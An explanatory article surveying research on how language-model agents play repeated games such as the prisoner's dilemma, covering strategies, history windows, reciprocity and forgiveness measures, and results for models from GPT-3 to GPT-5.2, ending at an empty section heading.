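# How language-model agents respond to past rounds in repeated games

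## Repeated games and how a language model comes to know the past

In a repeated game, the same players play a simple game many times, and each can see what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists use such games to study cooperation between parties whose interests partly conflict, since repetition lets players base their treatment of a partner on what happened before. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, programs that learn to continue text from huge collections of writing, as players. Human players remember the earlier rounds, while a language model reads about them in the text it receives before each move. Its treatment of a partner who has betrayed it can therefore depend only on what that text contains and how the model uses it.

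### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this work uses one game. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The usual payoffs, in points, with your own first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. These payoffs meet that condition, since 6 > 5. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used the same payoffs, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues,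 2026) used T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

In a single round, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about points will therefore defect whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Tewolde and colleagues found that the current models they tested almost always defected when there was only one round. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time.

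The public-goods game extends the same conflict to groups. Each of n players decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor α between 1 and n and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With three players and α = 1.5, each contributed point returns 1.5 points to the group but only half a point to the contributor, so each player does best by giving nothing while the others give.

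### Histories and strategies

In a repeated game, a player's move can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The history is the list of both players' moves in those rounds. Each round can end in four ways, so there are 4^t possible histories after t rounds, or more than a million after ten. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of cooperating, for every possible history, including the empty one before the first round.

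Most strategies that people discuss use very little of the history. *Always defect* ignores it. *Tit-for-tat*, which won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects. *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned R or T, the two high payoffs, and switches if it earned P or S.

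All four strategies are memory-one, meaning that each move depends only on the round before. An opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, fully describe each strategy. In the table below, CD means that you cooperated and the other player defected.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
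| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It may look odd that grim trigger, which holds a grudge for ever, needs only one round of memory. The player's own defection does the remembering: once it has started to defect, the previous round is never again CC. (Strictly, the row in the table also fires after the player's own accidental defection, which the verbal definition does not. Without accidents the two coincide.)

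The strategies respond differently when two players use the same one and one of them defects once by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, each in reply to the other's last defection. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, treat the result as a loss, and return to cooperation the round after.

Experimenters often report only two numbers per model: how often it cooperates after the other player cooperated, and how often it does so after the other player defected. Two numbers are easier to measure than four, but they combine cases that the table lists separately. Against an opponent who always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player alternates between C and D. It therefore cooperates after half of the defections, which can look like forgiveness even though the player isn't trying to reconcile. If an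 opponent defects once and then always cooperates, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger look identical, because a win-stay lose-shift player who defects against a steady cooperator keeps earning 5 and so keeps defecting.

### Known ends and uncertain ends

Whether repetition can sustain cooperation between self-interested players depends on what they know about when the game will end. Suppose both know that there are exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so the one-round argument applies and both defect. In round nine, both can foresee this, so they know that no move they make can earn cooperation or avoid punishment in round ten, and they defect again. The same reasoning extends back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round, but each step assumes that the other player reasons in the same way.

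People don't behave like this, and some models don't either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through ten-round games whose prompts stated the number of rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with the 10–20% typical of human subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to round nine and in none in round ten. Affonso likens the Gemini pattern to a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues, who showed that a player can benefit from a reputation for cooperating until no rounds remain in which to use it. The cooperation rates pool several games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, and the newest models played each pairing of game and opponent only once. The contrast between the two models is therefore more reliable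 than the exact figures.

The alternative design removes the last round from view. After each round a further round follows with a fixed continuation probability, written δ. Round one is certain, round two happens with probability δ, round three with probability δ², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If a game continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 5 rounds at δ = 0.8 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Because the chance of continuing is the same after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds never shrinks, and players can't use backward induction because they don't know which round will be the last.

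How large does δ have to be? Let both players use grim trigger, and consider a player who is tempted to defect. Continued cooperation earns R in every round that takes place, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting now earns T once, and then P in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again and the best reply to that is to defect as well. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

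R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8 a cooperator expects 15 points and a defector 5 + 4 = 9. At δ = 0.5 both expect 6. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment this game allows, so below 0.5 no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round. With a milder punishment, cooperation requires a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player can defect, cooperate while the other player retaliates, and defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation does at least as well only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds here.

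The condition makes cooperation possible, but not the only reasonable outcome. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that, if δ is high enough, grim-trigger play supports any outcome that every player prefers to a one-round equilibrium. They also point out that unconditional defection remains an equilibrium, so a model that defects in every round of such a game has made no logical error. They tested δ at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and play in the repeated game hardly changed. With their payoffs the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), again 0.5, so all three values lie above it and the theory gives little reason to expect a difference.

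Experimenters do not always play the game that they describe to the model. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, but played a fixed 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoff by the probability of reaching it, because ending games at random would have made the scores very noisy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told agents that the probability was 0.99 and describe interactions of 500 rounds. Fewer than one game in a hundred would last that long if the rounds really ended at random, so the length was presumably set separately. This does little harm as long as the agents cannot tell. Mixing results from games with a known last round and games with an open end is a more serious problem. Fontana and colleagues told their models that there would be 100 rounds, so in theory defection was correct from the start,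 and a cooperation rate from that setting doesn't measure the same thing as one from an open-ended game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) ran both kinds, with "Dice" sessions that continue with probability δ and "Finite" sessions with a known last round, to isolate the effect of expecting future rounds.

### The prompt as the only memory

The standard procedure comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games. The experimenters turned the payoff table into a few sentences of rules. In each round, they prompted each model separately with the rules, an account of the rounds so far and a question asking for a move. Each model answered with a single symbol. A program then added both moves and both scores to the account, which was included in the next round's prompt.

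The record, the account of earlier rounds in the prompt, is the only information that carries over from one round to the next. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text, stay the same throughout the game. Akata and colleagues say that all learning about the past happens "in context", that is, through the material in the prompt with no retraining. If the record leaves out a round, the model has no information about it.

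A short prompt for the prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.8 and the last three rounds in the record, might read:

> **Rules.** In each round, you and one other player pick J or F at the same time. If you both pick J, you get 3 points each. If you both pick F, you get 1 point each. If your picks differ, whoever picked F gets 5 and whoever picked J gets 0. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. Collect as many points as you can over the whole game. **Earlier rounds.** Round 4: you J, other J. Round 5: you J, other F. Round 6: you F, other J. **Question.** Do you pick J or F in round 7?

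J stands for cooperation and F for defection. Akata and colleagues chose neutral letters because words such as "cooperate" might steer the answer. Affonso also used letters, and drew the pair at random for each game. Fontana and colleagues kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and added running totals of moves and points. Tewolde and colleagues listed the newest round first and asked for a probability for each move, and their program used these probabilities to draw the move.

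The named strategies give different moves for this prompt. Tit-for-tat plays J because the other player has just returned to J. Grim trigger plays F because of the betrayal in round 5. Win-stay lose-shift also plays F, since F earned 5 points last time. The history window, k, is the number of past rounds in the record, which is 3 here. With k = 1, the record would show only round 6 and omit the betrayal in round 5. This would not affect tit-for-tat. A grim-trigger player could still infer from its own F that something had gone wrong, but not what.

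Later prompts usually leave out the model's reasons for its moves, along with old rounds. Many experiments ask the model to write out its reasoning before it moves (a chain of thought) or to justify the move briefly afterward. Fontana and colleagues asked for a reason with every move, but the record they sent back listed only moves and points. A model that defects once as a warning will see in the next prompt that it defected, but not that it planned to stop there.

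The arrangement also lets experimenters cut, lengthen or falsify the record while keeping everything else fixed, which they can never do with human subjects. With no record (k = 0), the model receives the same rules and the same question in every round. It may still cooperate, but it cannot reciprocate, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes a partner who cooperated from one who defected. In the prisoner's dilemma runs of Liu and colleagues, cooperation with no record ranged from 2.7% to 81.7% depending on the model, but it was 99% or more for every model when one past round was shown.

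A model can retrieve facts from the record of past rounds and still not act on them. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was given the complete history but cooperated after only 2.1% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 1.0% of their defections, so it barely responded to what they did. Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem in the experiments of Fontana and colleagues, where it drifted back to cooperating with an opponent who never cooperated. Fontana and colleagues had first checked whether their models could read the prompt by asking questions such as who had played what in a given round, and accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%.

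A model's moves alone don't show why it chose them. Always defecting is a coherent strategy that deliberately ignores the history, and from the outside it looks the same as failing to read the history. Written reasoning gives a partial view of the reasons. In one example from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model wrote that its opponent had defected in eight of ten rounds and that the match might end after the current round, then defected. Both points belong in a sound decision, but writing them down doesn't establish that they led to the move.

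## Do models open with cooperation and answer in kind?

In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, most of the models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 start by cooperating and then adjust to what the other player does. They do both much less reliably in other games and with partners who change every round.

### Telling reciprocity from its look-alikes

Axelrod called a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. Niceness only covers play up to the first defection by either side, so always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are all nice, although they behave very differently afterwards. Reciprocity covers that later play. A reciprocator cooperates more with players who cooperated and less with players who defected.

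Other kinds of player can pass for reciprocators. An unconditional cooperator makes the same moves as a reciprocator if its partner never defects. So if two copies of a model cooperate for a hundred rounds, we learn that both are nice, but not how either would respond to a defection. An exploiter defects on partners who keep cooperating, because that earns 5 points instead of 3. Against a partner who defects most of the time, it looks like a retaliator. To tell these types apart, experimenters need an opponent who sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects.

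The simplest measure is the conditional cooperation rate, which is how often a player cooperates, calculated separately for rounds after the other player cooperated and rounds after it defected. Tit-for-tat scores 100% after cooperation and 0% after defection, an unconditional cooperator scores 100% on both, and a player who always defects scores 0% on both. The difference between the two rates roughly measures reciprocity.

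These rates depend on the opponent as well as the model. Suppose a grim-trigger player meets someone who defects exactly once in ten rounds. If the defection comes in round 9, the grim-trigger player cooperates after each of its partner's cooperative moves, a rate of 100%. If it comes in round 2, the same strategy leads the player to cooperate after only one of eight, or 12.5%.

Strategy frequency estimation, a method that economists use on human data, fits whole strategies instead. The experimenter lists some candidates, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and assumes that a player follows one of them but slips now and then. If a strategy correctly predicts n of a player's m moves, and the player sticks to it with probability β in each round, the probability of seeing that sequence of moves is

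βⁿ(1 − β)^(m − n).

If β = 0.9 and tit-for-tat correctly predicts nine of ten moves while grim trigger predicts six, the sequence is 9³ = 729 times as probable under tit-for-tat. The method then searches for the mix of strategies that makes all the observed sequences most probable. It considers only the strategies on its list, so a model that follows none of them is still labelled with the closest one.

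### Older models against random opponents

Fontana and colleagues used both approaches on GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The results are dated, since the models are from 2022 to 2024, but the design is unusually easy to interpret. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds in every condition. The opponent was a program that cooperated with the same probability α in every round of a game, and the researchers varied α from 0 to 1 across games. The record of past play held the last ten rounds.

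Since the opponent ignores everything that the model does, we can calculate how often each named strategy would cooperate against it over 100 rounds:

| Strategy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | about 20% | about 50% | about 90% | 100% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
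| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that copied its opponent would trace a straight diagonal line as α rose. None of the three did.

Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every α below 1, then in nearly all of them at α = 1. This roughly matches the grim-trigger row, and grim trigger was also its best-fitting strategy at every α. Llama 2 hardly cooperated up to α = 0.4. Its cooperation then rose steeply, with the midpoint between 0.6 and 0.7, and its best-fitting strategy switched from grim trigger to always cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20–40% of rounds against opponents who mostly defected, and it never reached full cooperation, even against one who always cooperated. Its best fit also moved from grim trigger to always cooperate, but grim trigger describes its play only loosely, because a real grim-trigger player would cooperate in at most 2% of rounds when α is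 0.5 or lower.

Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative, but I think that label is doubtful because a model holding a grudge could get the same results. They score a model as "troublemaking" when it defects although the opponent has just cooperated, and a grim-trigger player also does this in every such round after the first betrayal. Defecting also always scores higher against an opponent whose moves don't depend on yours, by 1 + α points per round, where α is the opponent's probability of cooperating. Llama 3's low cooperation was therefore close to the score-maximising choice. It departed from that choice at α = 1, where it cooperated almost every time and gave up 2 points whenever it did.

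The team also scored three traits that Axelrod found in successful strategies: niceness, forgiveness (cooperating again after an opponent's defection) and retaliation (defecting straight after an unprovoked one). All three models were nice at every α. Against opponents who mostly defected, they also retaliated and seldom forgave. Against opponents who mostly cooperated, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily but did not retaliate, while Llama 3 rarely forgave unless α was 1. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same condition, a combination that tit-for-tat always has.

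The niceness result is weaker evidence at low α than at high α. At α = 0.2, the opponent defects within the first two rounds in 96% of games, so the score tests little more than the model's opening move. At α = 1, it tests all 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 had the lowest niceness of the three models, but at α = 1 it still played more than half of its games without defecting.

*Nicer Than Humans* takes its title from a comparison with laboratory experiments that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published in 2011. As Fontana and colleagues summarise them, 70–90% of people's strategies were close to always defect when another round was unlikely and the gap between T and R was large. When another round was more likely and the gap was smaller, people forgave more, and tit-for-tat made up a larger share of strategies. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 look more cooperative than people because they start out trusting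 in hostile conditions and cooperate unconditionally in friendly ones.

But for the human subjects, "hostile" meant payoffs and a horizon that discouraged cooperation, while for the models it meant an opponent who defected often, with the payoffs held fixed. The people also didn't know which round would be the last, while the models were told in their prompt that it would be the 100th. The fitted strategies can support the modest claim that these models opened more trustingly than many people do, but not an estimate of how much nicer the models were.

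### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Random opponents can't reward a reciprocator, since nothing it does affects them, but a tournament can. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI and Google alongside ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a "Bayesian" program that guesses which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply. In most of their seven tournaments, two copies of each entrant made a population of 24, and every agent played every other. After each of five phases, entrants with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them.

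The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round, set at 10%, 25% or 75% (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). The payoffs were the usual ones, which put the threshold for cooperation at δ = 0.5, so a player who cares only about points should defect when δ = 0.25.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when games were shorter, in 85% of its moves at δ = 0.9, 77% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same values of δ. In the shortest games, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

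The 96% has a simpler explanation than the collapse into unconditional cooperation that Payne and Alloui-Cros see in it. At δ = 0.25 a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation gets a high rate almost automatically, whether or not it would have retaliated later. The few later moves suggest that GPT-4o mini would have, since it defected in five of what must have been six cases where it had cooperated and met a defection. But it failed to open differently when the match was unlikely to continue past the first round.

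The researchers also measured how often the models cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, CD again means that the model cooperated and the other player defected. The first two rows come from the tournament with scripted strategies at δ = 0.9. The other rows come from a final tournament at the same δ, in which the only players were three language models, the Bayesian program and a random player.

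| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, scripted opponents | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scripted opponents | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly models | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly models | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly models | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

All three models reciprocated to some degree. They almost never broke off mutual cooperation, and they cooperated less after a defection. Gemini's rows are close to grim trigger, which would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was far more lenient.

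GPT-4o mini's rate after CD rose from 16% to 47% between the two tournaments, although the payoffs and δ were the same and only the population had changed. A conditional rate measured against one set of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would treat another. The low rates after DC are also ambiguous, because a model can reach that state either by exploiting a cooperator or by punishing an opponent who has just returned to cooperation, and the table doesn't distinguish the two.

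Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so small differences between conditions may be noise. They argue that the models reason about each match instead of recalling the literature, because the tournaments included random players and uncertain endings, and because models from different companies played differently. At δ = 0.25, 146 of 148 sampled Gemini explanations mention the chance of the match ending. A model that had learned the textbook rule "defect when the future is short" and applied it would also give such explanations. Differences in the companies' training could also lead their models to play differently without any further reasoning during play.

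### CoopEval: late-2025 models in four games

The tournament models were small and are now old. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tested more recent ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (once with reasoning and once without) and the open model Qwen3-30B, with GPT-4o as an older reference. Every model played every other, with each match-up repeated three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. In the repeated condition, the models saw a record of the last three rounds (k = 3) and were told that the continuation probability was 0.8.

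Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, the models played two games that are less familiar:

- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number earns it plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Undercutting the other player by one always looks tempting, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.
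- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing earns both 10 points. If the second player keeps the returns, the investor gets 0 and the second player 20. Without the extra investment, the points are 4 each if the second player keeps the returns, and 6 for the first player and 2 for the second if they are shared.

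To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table applies the same scale to the payoffs they report for each game.

| Game | One round | Same partners | Same partners, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
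| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, the payoffs make this score equal to the cooperation rate, with later rounds counting for less, so a score of 0.77 means that about 77% of moves were cooperative. In the trust game, the average payoff is 10 whenever the first player invests, whether or not the second player shares. The score of 0.89 therefore measures how often first players invested, and only indirectly whether second players shared.

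The recent models defected just as much in single rounds with reasoning as without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition changed their play sharply. They cooperated when they expected to meet the other player again, and a self-interested reciprocator should likewise defect in single rounds and cooperate in repeated ones. The six models differed little in the repeated game, with average payoffs from 1.70 for Qwen3-30B to 1.82 for GPT-5.2, where mutual cooperation earns 2.

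Whether models open with cooperation depends on the game. In the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even though they would play the same partners again. They were therefore not "nice" in Axelrod's sense of never defecting first. After such a start, cooperation has to recover from a record that already contains defections. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may be easier because it is simple or because it appears so often in training text. The public-goods game is also harder because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider hurts the other contributor too.

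The last column of the table simulates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earn the most. The simulation starts with equal shares of all six models. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share xᵢ changes according to its average payoff uᵢ against the current mix:

new xᵢ = xᵢ · e^(0.1·uᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ · e^(0.1·uⱼ).

Each model's behaviour stays fixed, and only its share of the population changes. In one-round games this selection removes the models that sometimes cooperate, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. In repeated games it does the reverse, because models that cooperate with each other earn the full reward every round, while those that defect early lose their partners' cooperation. As the cooperative models spread, the others more often meet partners they do badly against. In the traveler's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned the full 5 points against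 the final population, and Qwen3-30B earned less than 3.

The 0.59 figure is for these models playing in a mixed population, and the 0.99 figure is for the population that would remain if payoffs in this one game decided which models people used. Real users choose models for many other reasons. Each match-up had only three repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues rely on the aggregated results because individual pairings may not be statistically reliable.

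The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the justifications in each chain of thought. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. In repeated games, the models also often mentioned influencing the other player's later moves. Reciprocity, meaning rewarding or punishing past behaviour, came up only occasionally, mostly from Claude and from Gemini with reasoning. If these explanations are accurate, the models answer in kind mainly to increase their own payoff.

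Results for a newer model are similar. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95% of its moves over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 in 78%. When some of the agents were "extremists" who tended to defect persistently, the rates fell to 83% and 65%. The drop is consistent with reciprocity but doesn't establish it, because the rates include the extremists' own moves, which would lower them somewhat even if no other agent reacted.

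### When the partner is a stranger with a record

Direct reciprocity requires meeting the same partner again. In many settings, agents will meet new partners and have only a description of how those partners treated others. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by rematching players at random in every round. In one version, players saw their new partner's last three rounds. In a longer version, they also saw the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners.

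| Game | Same partners | New partners, own past | New partners, extended past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Cooperation was lower with new partners in every game, and lower still with the longer record. In the first round of the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before there was any record, every model except the two Gemini versions defected 50–100% of the time. After that, the models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in their previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet.

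In theory the longer record should help, because a stranger's defection is hard to interpret. A new partner who defected last round may have exploited a cooperator or punished someone who deserved it. A rule that biologists and economists call "standing" separates these cases by labeling every player good or bad, and a player turns bad only by defecting on partners who are all in good standing. Applying the rule takes information about the partner's partners, which only the longer record contains. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under a rule of this kind if δ is high enough and the record goes back far enough. The models did worse with the extra information, though they had it for only three rounds.

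One possible reason is that, as Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the experiment gave agents histories but no way to agree on a social norm for judging them. He adds that the extra information may have become clutter. The models' reasoning fits this explanation: with changing partners, 58% of their justifications mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions, a far higher share than in any other condition. Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval tests particular implementations, so a different reputation system could do better. A 2001 experiment found that people give more in some forms of indirect reciprocity than in direct reciprocity, but it used a different game, in which people who had received help could pass it on to someone else.

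Smaller and older models err in the opposite direction, by cooperating too much. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with data from human players. In one condition, they told the model that its opponent would change between rounds. People in the corresponding experiments cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. A player who doesn't expect to meet the same opponent again has no future cooperation to protect, so rates that high look more like unconditional cooperation than reciprocity.

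## Retaliation and forgiveness after a defection

Whether cooperation lasts in a repeated game depends on how the players respond to the first defection. In the best-known result on this question, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent who had defected once. The result is solid evidence of how GPT-4 played but much weaker evidence that it holds grudges, because a player who cared only about points would also have defected from the second round on.

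### Three measures of forgiveness

Retaliation means defecting in response to another player's defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after the other player has defected. A player can do both, as tit-for-tat does. A player is unforgiving if it keeps defecting after the other has gone back to cooperating, and grim trigger is the extreme case of this.

Fontana and colleagues turned both ideas into scores between 0 and 1:

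retaliatory = reactions / provocations

forgiving = forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties)

A provocation is a defection by the opponent in the first round or straight after the model cooperated. A reaction is a defection by the model in the round after a provocation. A penalty is a defection by the model after the opponent has defected and then cooperated. Penalties are in the denominator of the forgiveness score, so a longer punishment lowers the score. Fontana and colleagues don't spell out what a forgiven defection is, but they class tit-for-tat as forgiving, so retaliating once and then cooperating must count as forgiving the defection.

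Suppose an opponent defects in round 1 of ten and then always cooperates. A player who defects in rounds 2 to 5 and cooperates from round 6 has forgiven one defection but imposed three penalties, in rounds 3, 4 and 5, so it scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Round 2 is not a penalty because the player had not yet seen the opponent cooperate. A player who defects in every round from round 2 imposes eight penalties and scores 0/(1 + 8) = 0.

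Other researchers use the same word for different quantities. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a player forgives only if it cooperates in the turn immediately after a defection. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) counts how often a player cooperates when the opponent has defected and then come back to cooperation. For the opponent in the example, the measures give:

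| Player | Cooperates right after the defection | Cooperates once the opponent has returned | Score of Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Defect in rounds 2–5, then cooperate | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Papers define forgiveness differently, and tit-for-tat is perfectly forgiving under some definitions and not forgiving at all under others. If forgiveness means cooperating right after a defection, every reply to a defection either forgives or retaliates. The two rates then add up to 100%, and a player can be more forgiving only by retaliating less. Forgiveness rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

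### GPT-4 against an opponent who defects once

Akata and colleagues tested how GPT-4 responds to a planted defection, which is a single defection by a scripted opponent. The opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and labelled the options F and J. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. GPT-4 answered with a single token (a short unit of text), so it wrote no reasoning first. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0, so GPT-4 always gave its most probable answer. Replaying the same game at that setting adds almost no information.

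GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It earned 90 points and the opponent 10.

Akata and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models in the journal version of their paper (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Each model also played an opponent who always cooperated. The defection counts below are calculated from the rates and scores in the paper.

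| Model | Defections against always cooperate | Defections against defect once | Points against defect once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 74 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 72 |

Claude 2 defected about as often against the unconditional cooperator as against the opponent who had defected, so its defections were hardly a response to the betrayal. The older text-davinci-003 exploited the unconditional cooperator for nine rounds but retaliated only once against the opponent who had defected. GPT-4 was the only model that began defecting because of the planted defection. It cooperated with the unconditional cooperator in every round, including the last, giving up 2 points each time.

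Akata and colleagues then checked whether their wording had produced the result. They randomised the order of the options, replaced F and J with other letters, and expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words. Mutual cooperation was possible in at most nine rounds out of ten against this opponent, but its rate stayed at 0.1 or below for every combination of letters and units except two, both of which used coins. They conclude that no particular feature of the prompt caused the reluctance to forgive. That seems right for the general pattern, though the two exceptions show that a trivial change of unit could sometimes alter GPT-4's play.

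Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 information about its opponent in two further runs. In one, they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, to find out whether it had failed to notice the pattern. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible play against that opponent. In the other, they told GPT-4 that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3.

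A 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found that people forgive more when they know that others' moves can go wrong. This finding was the basis for telling GPT-4 that the other player can make mistakes. The human subjects played games with no fixed end, while GPT-4 played exactly ten rounds. GPT-4's opponent also never made a mistake, because its defection was scripted. The run therefore shows how GPT-4 reacts to a sentence about mistakes, which it may have taken as a hint to be lenient.

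### A grudge or free points?

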